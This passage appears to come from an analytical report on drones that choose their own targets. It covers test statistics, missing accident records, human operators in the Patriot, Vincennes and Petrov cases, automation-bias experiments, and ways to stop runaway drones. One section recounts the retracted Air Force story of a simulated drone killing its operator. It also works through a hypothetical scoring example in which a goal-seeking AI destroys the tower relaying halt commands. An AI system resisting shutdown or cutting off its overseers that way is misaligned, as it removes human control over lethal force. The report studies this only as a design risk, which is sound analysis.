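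Unlike the other kinds of failure, enemy deception is deliberate. Interfering with a drone's navigation can make it search the wrong place, which may be what happened to the Ukrainian drones that hit an oil facility in Latvia. An enemy can also build decoys or disguise its own vehicles. Investigators learned what the drones attack from code on the unencrypted computers found in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian engineers could use the same code to work out what a decoy should look like.

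### What a clean test can show

Tests can reveal how often a drone fails, but a test in which nothing goes wrong says less than it seems to. Suppose that a drone makes a wrong attack on a share *q* of its launches, and that the launches are independent, so the result of one does not help to predict the next. The chance of *n* launches without a wrong attack is then

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Testers usually take the highest plausible rate after a clean test to be the value of *q* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. When *q* is small, the chance of a clean result, (1 − *q*)^*n*, is close to e^(−*qn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is about 3/*n*. Inspectors could use this rule when checking a drone's limits.

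After 300 trials without a wrong attack, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate of wrong attacks is below about 3/300, or 1%. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 launches would result in about 100 wrong attacks. The table shows the chance that drones with different true rates would pass the same test.

| True rate of wrong attacks | Chance of 300 clean trials | Wrong attacks expected in 10,000 launches |
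|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 50 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 200 |

A test of 300 trials would probably catch a drone that attacks the wrong target 2% of the time. It is much worse at distinguishing a drone with an error rate of 0.1% from one with a rate of 0.5%, since the second would still pass more than a fifth of the time. A single wrong attack in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the estimated error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

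Small trials show very little. Even if all ten drones near Bakhmut had attacked only proper targets, their true rate of wrong attacks could have been as high as 26%. (For so few trials the 3/*n* rule is only rough, and gives 30%.)

These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of real use. Launches on the same range, in the same weather and against the same vehicles tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, testers might make 100 launches on each of three days, with the weather determining whether all of that day's launches succeeded or all failed. They would have only three independent results, and even if every launch succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%.

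Simulation lets developers run far more trials, but it makes it harder to judge how those trials differ from real conditions. According to Rzeczpospolita, Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the New York Times that the drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia had been trained in virtual reality. A developer could run a million simulated flights without a wrong attack and calculate an upper limit of three wrong attacks per million flights, but that limit would apply only to the simulation. If no simulated petrol station had a tall building in front of it, the developer would not learn that the drone could not steer round such a building.

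Conditions in a war also change after the test. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools the classifier will use it again, so a mistake that was rare in testing can become common within days. The army changes its own drones too. Small Wars Journal notes that military institutions developed around hardware that changed little during its service, whereas a week after delivery, a software update can significantly expand what a drone does. Test results from the old version may not apply to the new one.

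For the same reason, the long service of older autonomous weapons is weak evidence about cheap drones with cameras. In a 2021 statement reprinted by Rešlová, the ICRC said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. A good record under those conditions would not show how a drone behaves searching a city without a link to its operator.

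### Why nobody knows the accident rate

Researchers can't calculate an accident rate for drones that choose their own targets, because they know neither the number of wrong attacks nor the total number of attacks. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Meduza reports that they arrived in waves. If the drone that hit the apartment building was the only one in 60 launches to go wrong, the rate was 1.7%. If there were 600 launches, it was 0.17%. Any wrong attacks that nobody recognised would raise either rate.

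Automated attacks on the wrong target are easy to overlook. For seven weeks after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, the public had no reason to distinguish them from deaths caused by other Russian drones. Drones that work as intended also destroy much of the evidence when they explode. Reporters could photograph the computers inside two drones because neither had detonated. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that malfunctioned, which may not be typical of the rest.

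Governments disclose some cases and not others for their own reasons. Ukraine publicised a Russian drone that killed Ukrainian civilians, but it has not confirmed its own test near Bakhmut. In Russian-occupied Crimea, it has also tested drones that select their own targets. Meduza wrote in August that nobody had reported deaths from those attacks, but Ukraine would have trouble seeing what such drones had hit in Russian-held territory.

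Public databases of AI accidents cannot fill the gap, because they depend on news coverage. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one in which software summarises news stories. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) says the drone hit the petrol station, but it missed. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* calls the test near Bakhmut "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, but the story rests on one manufacturer's account. The OECD warns users not to present the entries as its official views. Counting the entries would mainly show how often journalists had written about such drones.

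A useful rate would require records that armies keep for every launch, including those on which the drone attacks nothing. They would need to contain:

- the software version, target profile and limits on area and time
- the picture and score that led to each attack, and whether an operator had a working link
- what the drone hit, and whom it killed or injured
- the cause of any wrong attack, so that a steering fault does not count as a classification error.

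The log described earlier would record the settings but not the outcome. A drone with a working link could send its last picture before impact. When jamming blocks the link, a second drone could film the area afterwards, as happened near Bakhmut, although it may arrive after survivors have moved the dead and injured. Someone outside the launching unit would also have to check the results against hospital records and witness accounts, because the unit may not know about its mistakes or may not want to report them.

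To compare software with human operators, an army would need the same records for its piloted drones. Ukraine's defence ministry already counts successful strikes, so it could start by recording which of them hit the wrong target.

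## Whether human operators catch errors or add them

Until armies keep such records, the evidence about human operators comes mainly from a few incidents and from experiments. Operators act as a fail-safe only if they refuse at least some of the wrong attacks that software proposes. An operator who misreads the screen may also cause a disaster that the software alone would not have.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

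Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. As the Tornado began to descend, the battery's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. According to Scharre, the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, which the crew gave.

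The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong before the Patriot crew decided to fire. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough for a descending aircraft to match. The battery sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault that its airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about nearby aircraft.

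The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They followed the rules of engagement, but a Patriot operating automatically would also have fired on the Tornado, so requiring their approval did not make the decision any safer.

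Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which he attributes to radar interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

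The American military's Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's version, the human check failed because the officer did not realise what the machine would do next, whereas in Central Command's, people treated two reports as independent confirmation even though two batteries of the same type can easily make the same mistake.

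Both shootings took place while friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine attacks by enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the Patriot had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as real ones. The board judged that a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks was a poor match for these conditions, and it recommended giving operators more control.

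After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, and none fired again during the invasion. People did eventually stop the errors, as Scharre's argument predicts, but they did not do so after the first deaths, and the second shooting followed 11 days later. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

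### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American warship Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew of the Vincennes believed it was descending at the speed of a fighter, possibly to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, he found that the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis defence system, a network of radars and computers.

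Another American warship, the Sides, was tracking the airliner with its own data. Its crew judged the plane non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, but that judgment did not stop the launch.

The crew introduced the error according to both the findings reported in the press and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The paper goes further and says that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

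The crew were under severe stress, and Captain Rogers made matters worse by assuming the aircraft was a threat until shown otherwise. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, then America's most senior military officer, as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

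This kind of disaster is less likely with a drone that attacks only when its classifier proposes a target and an operator approves it. The crew of the Vincennes could attack because of their own misreading alone. The drone's operator can still approve a wrong proposal or refuse a right one, but cannot attack an object that the software has not proposed.

Using an operator can still indirectly lead to more wrong attacks, because an army may accept less reliable software if it expects a person to check the results. In the earlier example, the classifier made 158 false matches at the middle threshold and 495 at the low one. An army might use the middle threshold for a drone without an operator, but the low one for a drone with an operator so that it finds eight more tanks. The operator would then have to refuse more than 68% of the false matches to bring wrong attacks below 158. An operator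 who refused half of them would leave about 248 wrong attacks, compared with 158 for the drone without an operator.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that watched for nuclear attack. His computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Soviet doctrine required him to report the warning to his superiors as an attack, but he reported it as a false alarm. Soviet satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile engines.

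Petrov was not certain he was right. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had decided "I would not trust the computer", according to Noel Sharkey's Scientific American article *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Scharre writes that Petrov doubted the satellite warning because a first strike of only five missiles made no sense to him, and he suspected an error in a new computer system.

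Sharkey argues that an autonomous system given the same inputs as Petrov would have decided to fire. That depends on how it was programmed. Its developers could have set it to ignore any attack by fewer than 50 missiles, but they would have had to think of this rule beforehand, whereas Petrov worked it out during the alarm.

Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error that a machine has repeated five times, but not how often people do. He did not control any missiles, and Scharre notes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a warning from him. If the attack had been real, people would remember his decision as a catastrophic failure to trust the computer.

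### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how often people defer to software by giving 9,000 adults the same task and making some of the advice wrong. The participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail.

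After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their first answer.

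Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the researchers' model, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

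However, changing an answer is not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

To measure mistakes more directly, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the young civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the AI was described as well tested, while the description made little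 difference to the civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy, had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that the researchers included people whose first answer already matched the advice. Those people had no reason to change their answers, so counting them as having rejected the advice would be misleading.

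Two differences suggest that real operators would do worse than the cadets. First, the cadets chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator may see a box labelled "tank" from the start. Second, the cadets' advice was wrong about half the time, and weapon software that inaccurate would never reach the front. After hundreds of correct proposals, an operator has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong, and a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when the software is consistently accurate.

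Hawley describes the same problem in Patriot crews. An American general, asking for help after the shootings, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An experiment with ten short rounds cannot reproduce those conditions.

### The operator's time budget

If it takes 30 seconds to review a proposed attack, one operator can check 120 an hour. When more arrive, the operator has to spend less time on each, let some through unreviewed or make them wait. The table shows each possibility for one operator receiving evenly spaced requests.

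| Requests per hour | Time for each if the operator looks at all of them | Unseen after one hour at 30 seconds each | Wait for the last request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 seconds | 0 | None |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 0 | None |
| 240 | 15 seconds | 120 | 1 hour |
| 600 | 6 seconds | 480 | 4 hours |

A drone cannot usually wait an hour for an answer, because its battery runs down and the target moves, so a long delay has the same effect as a refusal. An army that does not want to lose those attacks will be tempted to automatically approve requests that no operator has seen. At 240 requests an hour, half would then go through without any human judgement.

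The thirty-second figure is an assumption. An operator could reject a tractor in an open field in three seconds, while a vehicle under trees might take minutes. Sharkey writes that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. If every decision needed a minute, one operator could make only 60 an hour. The Patriot crew had about a minute, but it did not help them because they had no new information to consider.

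Weekly averages also understate the operators' workload during an attack. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify 12,000 objects a week. Spread evenly, that would be about 71 an hour, which one operator at a time could check. But if a tenth of them appeared during a two-hour Russian assault, one operator would have to check 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Five operators working without a break would have 30 seconds for each.

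The Cipher Brief reports that cheap drones and AI have cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from days to minutes. It also says the rubber-stamping it fears in Ukraine has already happened in other conflicts, including Gaza. But Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from Lavender, a system that suggested suspected combatants, were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, slower reviews would not have solved the problem.

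Software can also reduce the number of people who look at each target. Kahn and colleagues report that a unit of 20 people using Maven, an American system that helps find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An army could use some of the labour it saves to check proposed targets more carefully, or use all of it to attack more targets.

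The number of people needed does not by itself rule out a real human check on each strike. Ukraine counted 200,218 successful drone strikes in June 2026. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would have taken about 1,670 hours, a month's work for roughly ten people on 40-hour weeks. Even with ten proposed strikes to review for every successful one, about a hundred people would be enough. The difficulty is having enough of them awake, free and connected to the right drones during an assault.

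### Where automation does better

The Patriot's record against missiles is evidence in favour of automation. The Defense Science Board reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending in 2003. It classed eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Hawley, who had warned against the automatic mode since 1992, accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for people to take part in directly. He also warns that an operator who trusts the system too little may interfere with it during a mass attack.

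Scharre writes that autopilots have made air travel safer, and Sharkey notes that the X-47B, an uncrewed American jet, could land on an aircraft carrier even in windy conditions. One way to measure the benefit of automation would be to compare accident rates for automatic and manual landings by the same type of drone, on the same runways and in similar weather. Without those controls, a lower rate might only reflect better aircraft or easier runways.

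Software has several advantages when it lands a drone. The runway's location is known, and nobody has disguised it. Instruments measure height and speed throughout the approach, so the software can correct small errors before they grow. If the approach goes badly, the drone can often climb and try again. Developers also see the result of every landing and can use it to improve the software.

Choosing a target has almost none of these advantages. The target may be missing or an enemy decoy, and an attack cannot be undone. If the drone explodes out of sight, developers may never learn what it hit. A drone that attacks a tank may also have to account for the people beside it, whereas landing software does not have to judge whether landing is right. A good landing record is therefore better evidence for last-mile autonomy than for letting software choose the target.

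### When a check is worth having

An operator who relies on the same information as the software may repeat its mistake. The Patriot crew mainly had a symbol on a radar screen and an unanswered radio signal. Petrov could compare the alarm with what he knew about nuclear strategy, and the crew of the Sides had their own data. Many drone operators may have no independent information. Bode and Watts warn in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that operators of these drones may not always be able to verify a target visually, although most manufacturers say a person authorises each strike.

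Training can help operators use the information they have. Hawley criticises the Army for drilling Patriot crews in routine procedures instead of difficult and ambiguous cases. The Army later added scenarios like the 2003 shootings and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But he writes that the Army did not lengthen training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new Patriot software, similar errors still occurred, especially when events did not follow the script.

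Operators must also be able to refuse an attack without serious consequences. The crews of the Patriot and the Vincennes believed they were under attack and might die if they waited. Petrov had to depart from doctrine. A drone operator far from the target is usually in a better position, since refusing to attack a parked tank may only mean missing an opportunity. An operator could therefore probably be more useful in attacks of this kind than the incidents of 1988 and 2003 suggest, if there is enough time to look.

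Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose that a share *w* of its proposals are wrong, and that the operator refuses a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *a* of the right ones. If a wrong attack does harm *H* and a right attack has value *V*, the check is worth having when

*H* × *w* × *c* > *V* × (1 − *w*) × *a*.

This leaves out the harm caused by delay. In the example with rare tanks, 64% of the proposals were wrong. Few armies would object to an operator who refused 90% of the wrong proposals and 5% of the right ones, because in every 1,000 proposals that operator would prevent 576 wrong attacks and only 18 right ones.

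With better software or more real targets, only 2% of the proposals might be wrong, and a bored operator might catch only half of those. If the operator still refused 5% of the right ones, then out of 1,000 proposals they would prevent ten wrong attacks and block 49 right ones. Keeping the operator could easily be worthwhile if each wrong attack would have hit a bus, but it would do more harm than good if the drones were interceptors and the 49 missed targets were attack drones on their way to a city.

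### A trial that would measure it

An army could measure *c* and *a* without firing a weapon. It would run the classifier on recorded drone footage in which investigators had already established what each object was, then send the classifier's proposals to working drone operators. Some operators would see the classifier's label at once, while others would have to identify the object before the label appeared. If the second group caught more errors, the army could change the display at little cost.

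The trial should also vary the workload, for example 60, 120 and 240 requests an hour, and last for full shifts. Wrong proposals should be about as rare as in real use. For each group, the army would record how many wrong and how many right proposals the operators refused, and how long they took. It could then compare the results with what would have happened if the drone had carried out every proposal.

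Such a trial takes a long time when errors are rare. To reliably tell a group that catches 70% of wrong proposals from one that catches 50%, the army would need about 93 wrong proposals in each group. If 2% of the proposals were wrong, each group would have to review about 4,650 proposals, which would take about 39 hours at 120 an hour. The army would have to spread this work over many operators, because one unusually careful person could distort the result.

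An army that already requires operators to approve strikes could keep testing them by occasionally adding recorded pictures of tractors, ambulances and empty lorries to their queue. Approving one of these would not launch a weapon, but it would show the army that the operator had stopped checking the pictures.

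## How a drone without an operator is stopped

Without a radio link, an operator who sees a drone attacking the wrong targets may be unable to stop it, and something else has to end the attacks. The table lists the main possibilities, none of which works every time.

| What stops the drone | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A halt command | A working link to an operator | Jamming, distance or a fault cuts the link |
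| A lost-link procedure, which is what the program does when the connection fails | Correct software and navigation | The drone flies somewhere else |
| A timer | A clock and a sensible time limit | The situation changes before the time is up |
| A boundary | An accurate estimate of position | A wrong estimate moves the boundary |
| Self-destruction | A trigger and an explosive charge | It does not go off, or goes off at the wrong moment |
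| An empty magazine | A small supply of munitions | Every munition may already have hit the wrong target |
| An empty battery or fuel tank | No way to recharge or refuel | The drone lands and waits, or recharges |
| Shooting it down | Somebody finding and hitting it | Nobody detects the drone, or the shots miss |

### Resisting a shutdown and missing the reason for one

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London that a drone had killed its operator in a simulation. In his account, quoted in DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone ‘killed’ its human operator during tests*, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missiles, but the operator sometimes refused to let it attack. When its trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

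The Air Force said it had never run such a simulation. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton then said he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still called the outcome plausible. Full Fact reports in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that the thought experiment came from outside the military, but it could not establish where. The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone.

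A hypothetical example illustrates why an AI with a goal might resist being switched off. Suppose a drone gets one point for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator refuses four of the attacks. The drone scores six if it obeys, but can score ten if it kills the operator first. A five-point penalty for killing the operator would cut that ten to five, so obeying would score higher. But the drone could still score ten by destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders, because that carries no penalty.

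A drone running a fixed loop does not track a score or plan ahead. It attacks only what matches its target profile, so it would destroy the tower only if its classifier misidentified it as a target. The drone stops if it receives a halt command and is programmed to obey it. The danger is that it keeps attacking when no command arrives, even after a ceasefire.

Developers of a goal-seeking AI would have to ensure that it gained nothing by preventing its own shutdown. Developers of a drone that runs a fixed loop only have to add stopping conditions, but they have to think of them beforehand. Turchin mentions three simple restrictions for autonomous drones: switching off after ten hours, staying inside a defined area, and not attacking women and children. The drone needs only a clock for the first and an estimate of its position for the second. The third would require another classifier, which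 would make errors of its own.

### When the link fails

A halt command works only if it reaches the drone. Developers can reduce this problem by having the ground station send a short signal every second permitting the drone to continue, and programming the drone to stop attacking when the signals cease. A broken link then has the same effect as a halt command, but an enemy can also stop the attack by jamming the signals.

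When a drone loses contact with its operator, its lost-link procedure determines what it does. It might fly home, if it can determine its position and has enough power left. It might circle until the link returns, which gives the operator a chance to regain control but drains the battery. If it lands immediately, it may come down armed among civilians or enemy troops. If it continues its mission and attacks by itself, nobody can intervene.

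A drone that loses its radio link can stop attacking at the first missed signals and wait five minutes before flying home. Radio links often drop for a few seconds, so a drone that turned back at every interruption would rarely finish a flight. If it kept attacking once a minute during the wait, it could make five more attacks.

The procedure itself can be faulty. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound uncrewed helicopter, in Maryland when the operator lost contact with it. Its program should have brought it straight back to the airfield, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. Instead, it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way and entered the restricted airspace around Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space* reports that it was still about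 40 miles from the city. The operator regained control by switching to another ground station, and the Navy traced the problem to a software anomaly.

By then, Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are little evidence of whether the lost-link procedure works, because it runs only when the link fails. If the link had failed once every 50 hours, the Navy would have seen the procedure run only about 20 times. Even 20 successes would have been consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%. To learn whether a drone responds correctly, testers have to cut the link on purpose, many times and in different places.

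American Predator drones have also disappeared after losing contact:

- On 20 April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost the link that sends data from the aircraft to the ground. The US Air Force (2009) reported that it did not return to base and that its wreckage turned up the next day, downwind of its last known position.
- On 13 May 2009 another Predator lost the same link. It did not return either, and nobody had located a crash site by September, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).
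- On 4 September 2017 a crew lost the satellite link to a third Predator about 16 hours into its mission. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) says that its location was still unknown more than a year later.

A Predator needs its crew to fire a missile, so it could not attack after losing the link. A drone that chose its own targets could have kept attacking after it vanished from the operators' screens.

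### Timers, boundaries and self-destruction

A timer needs neither a link nor an estimate of position, so it still works when jamming has disabled both, but it can't respond to events such as civilians entering the area. If the timer only triggers a flight home, the drone still needs to navigate. If it cuts power to the fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, the drone can no longer detonate in the normal way, wherever it is.

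A geographic boundary is less dependable than a time limit, because it shifts with any error in the drone's estimate of its position. The two work well together, since a navigation error does not affect the clock.

A second safeguard adds less protection if the same fault can disable both. Suppose a timer and a boundary each fail on 5% of flights. If the failures are independent, both fail on 25 flights in 10,000. If the two safeguards run on the same computer, and a fault in that computer disables them together on a further 1% of flights, both fail on about 125 flights in 10,000. The date-line failure in the American F-22s was a shared fault of this kind. A separate clock with its own small battery would be a better backup than more code on the same computer.

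Safeguards can also cause trouble. Scharre describes how an automatic valve opened to relieve pressure during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, as designed, but then failed to close. A third of the water in the reactor's core escaped. The valve's indicator light had also failed, and the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the valve was open.

A drone that can self-destruct carries a mechanism that could be triggered by mistake. A Fire Scout operator once accidentally started the helicopter's self-destruct sequence when a wire from his headset pressed the space bar, according to Fox News' *Single Keystroke Nearly Self-Destructs Unmanned Navy Copter*. The procedure had several steps, and the Navy saved the aircraft. Extra steps make an accident less likely but give the mechanism more ways to fail when somebody needs it. Even a self-destruct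 that works as intended drops debris on whatever is below.

### Shooting down a runaway

On 13 September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper, an armed drone larger than the Predator, during a combat mission in Afghanistan. According to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crewed aircraft brought it down because it was on course to leave the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that the drone was heading for Tajikistan and that its controllers had tried repeatedly to regain control. An F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out the drone's engine. At the last minute the controllers got the link back and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

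Russia probably had to do the same on 5 October 2024 with an S-70, an experimental combat drone weighing more than 20 tonnes. Britain's defence ministry, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone as it flew west over the front line and chosen to destroy it. Analysts in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* suspect that Ukrainian jamming cut the link. Video appears to show a Russian Su-57 fighter chasing the drone, but neither government had commented officially. Shooting the drone down may not have kept its technology secret, because the British ministry expected the loss to give Ukraine valuable intelligence.

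In both cases a fighter was close enough to catch a large aircraft that its owners wanted to stop. Smaller drones that stray into another country are harder to stop. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot down some of them. Poland considered the incursion deliberate and Russia denied targeting the country, so nobody outside Russia can say how many had gone off course. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Escalates Border Strikes as More Drones Enter NATO Airspace* describes a rise in such crossings since 2022.

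Many of the stray drones of 2026 were Ukrainian ones heading for targets in north-western Russia. By early December they had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit the chimney of a power station. In August people found the wreckage of another, and the authorities still do not know when it crossed the border. A Romanian jet shot down a third on 19 May. Fornusek's *NATO jet downs suspected stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia* describes this as the first such case.

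Other attempts were less successful. On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, and one of the alerts covered a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed both times. Defenders also had to tell drones apart from what may have been weather balloons, which were sighted dozens of times (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). On 27 November, Latvia sent an interceptor drone after another intruder, but the interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

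Estonia's defence minister lists human and technical errors in setting routes among the possible causes of the drone incursions. Finland's prime minister has suggested Russian jamming, and Ukraine says that Russia deliberately redirected some of the drones, according to The Straits Times' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders*. The cause determines which safeguard would have helped. A second person checking the route before launch might catch a wrong coordinate, but could do nothing about interference during the flight. A timer could stop the drone in either case if it ran out before the drone crossed the border.

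There is little public evidence that the strays were selecting targets, apart from the theory about the drones that hit the oil facility in Latvia in May. Many were probably flying to coordinates set before launch. The strays still did political damage in Latvia, where the defence minister and then the prime minister resigned after the oil facility was hit, and the governing coalition collapsed. A stray that could choose its own targets would be more dangerous, because it would keep looking for something to attack in a country that was not at war.

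### Running out of ammunition and power

If nobody stops the drone, it stops attacking when it runs out of munitions or power. Until then, it may waste both on targets it has already destroyed. Suppose a drone with four munitions destroys a tank, and its classifier still recognises the burnt-out hull as a tank. Unless its program records what it has hit, the drone will match the hull again on its next pass. With five minutes between attacks, it would use its other three munitions on the wreck within 15 minutes. Ten single-use drones sent to the same wood could all dive into the same tank, which would waste nine of them.

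The drone may also stay in the air after its last attack. If it can fly for eight hours and its program has no instruction for running out of bombs, it will keep searching for hours. Even without bombs, it can collide with an aircraft or crash into a house.

A battery limits a flight more strictly than a magazine does, but how long it lasts depends on what the drone is doing. If a battery stores *E* watt-hours, the drone uses *P* watts, and a solar panel supplies an average of *S* watts, then as long as *P* is greater than *S* the battery lasts

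*E* / (*P* − *S*) hours.

The table applies this to a small drone with a 100-watt-hour battery. The drone uses 300 watts in flight and 5 watts when landed with only its camera and computer running. The figures are illustrative and leave out charging losses.

| What the drone is doing | Power used | Average solar power | Time until the battery is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | 300 W | None | 20 minutes |
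| Watching from the ground | 5 W | None | 20 hours |
| Watching, with a panel in poor light | 5 W | 1 W | 25 hours |
| Watching, with a panel in good light | 5 W | 4 W | 100 hours |
| Watching, with a panel that covers its needs | 5 W | 5 W | No fixed end |

One minute of flight uses as much energy as an hour of watching. If the drone flies five minutes to a roadside and keeps enough power for five more, it has 50 watt-hours left, enough to watch for ten hours. In Ukraine, both sides already land piloted drones beside roads and take off again when a vehicle approaches. A drone that selected its own targets could do the same without anyone monitoring the camera feed.

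This makes a small battery less useful as a limit that inspectors can check. A battery that allows this drone thirty minutes of flight stores 150 watt-hours, enough for thirty hours on the ground. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the drone cannot restart its motors after landing.

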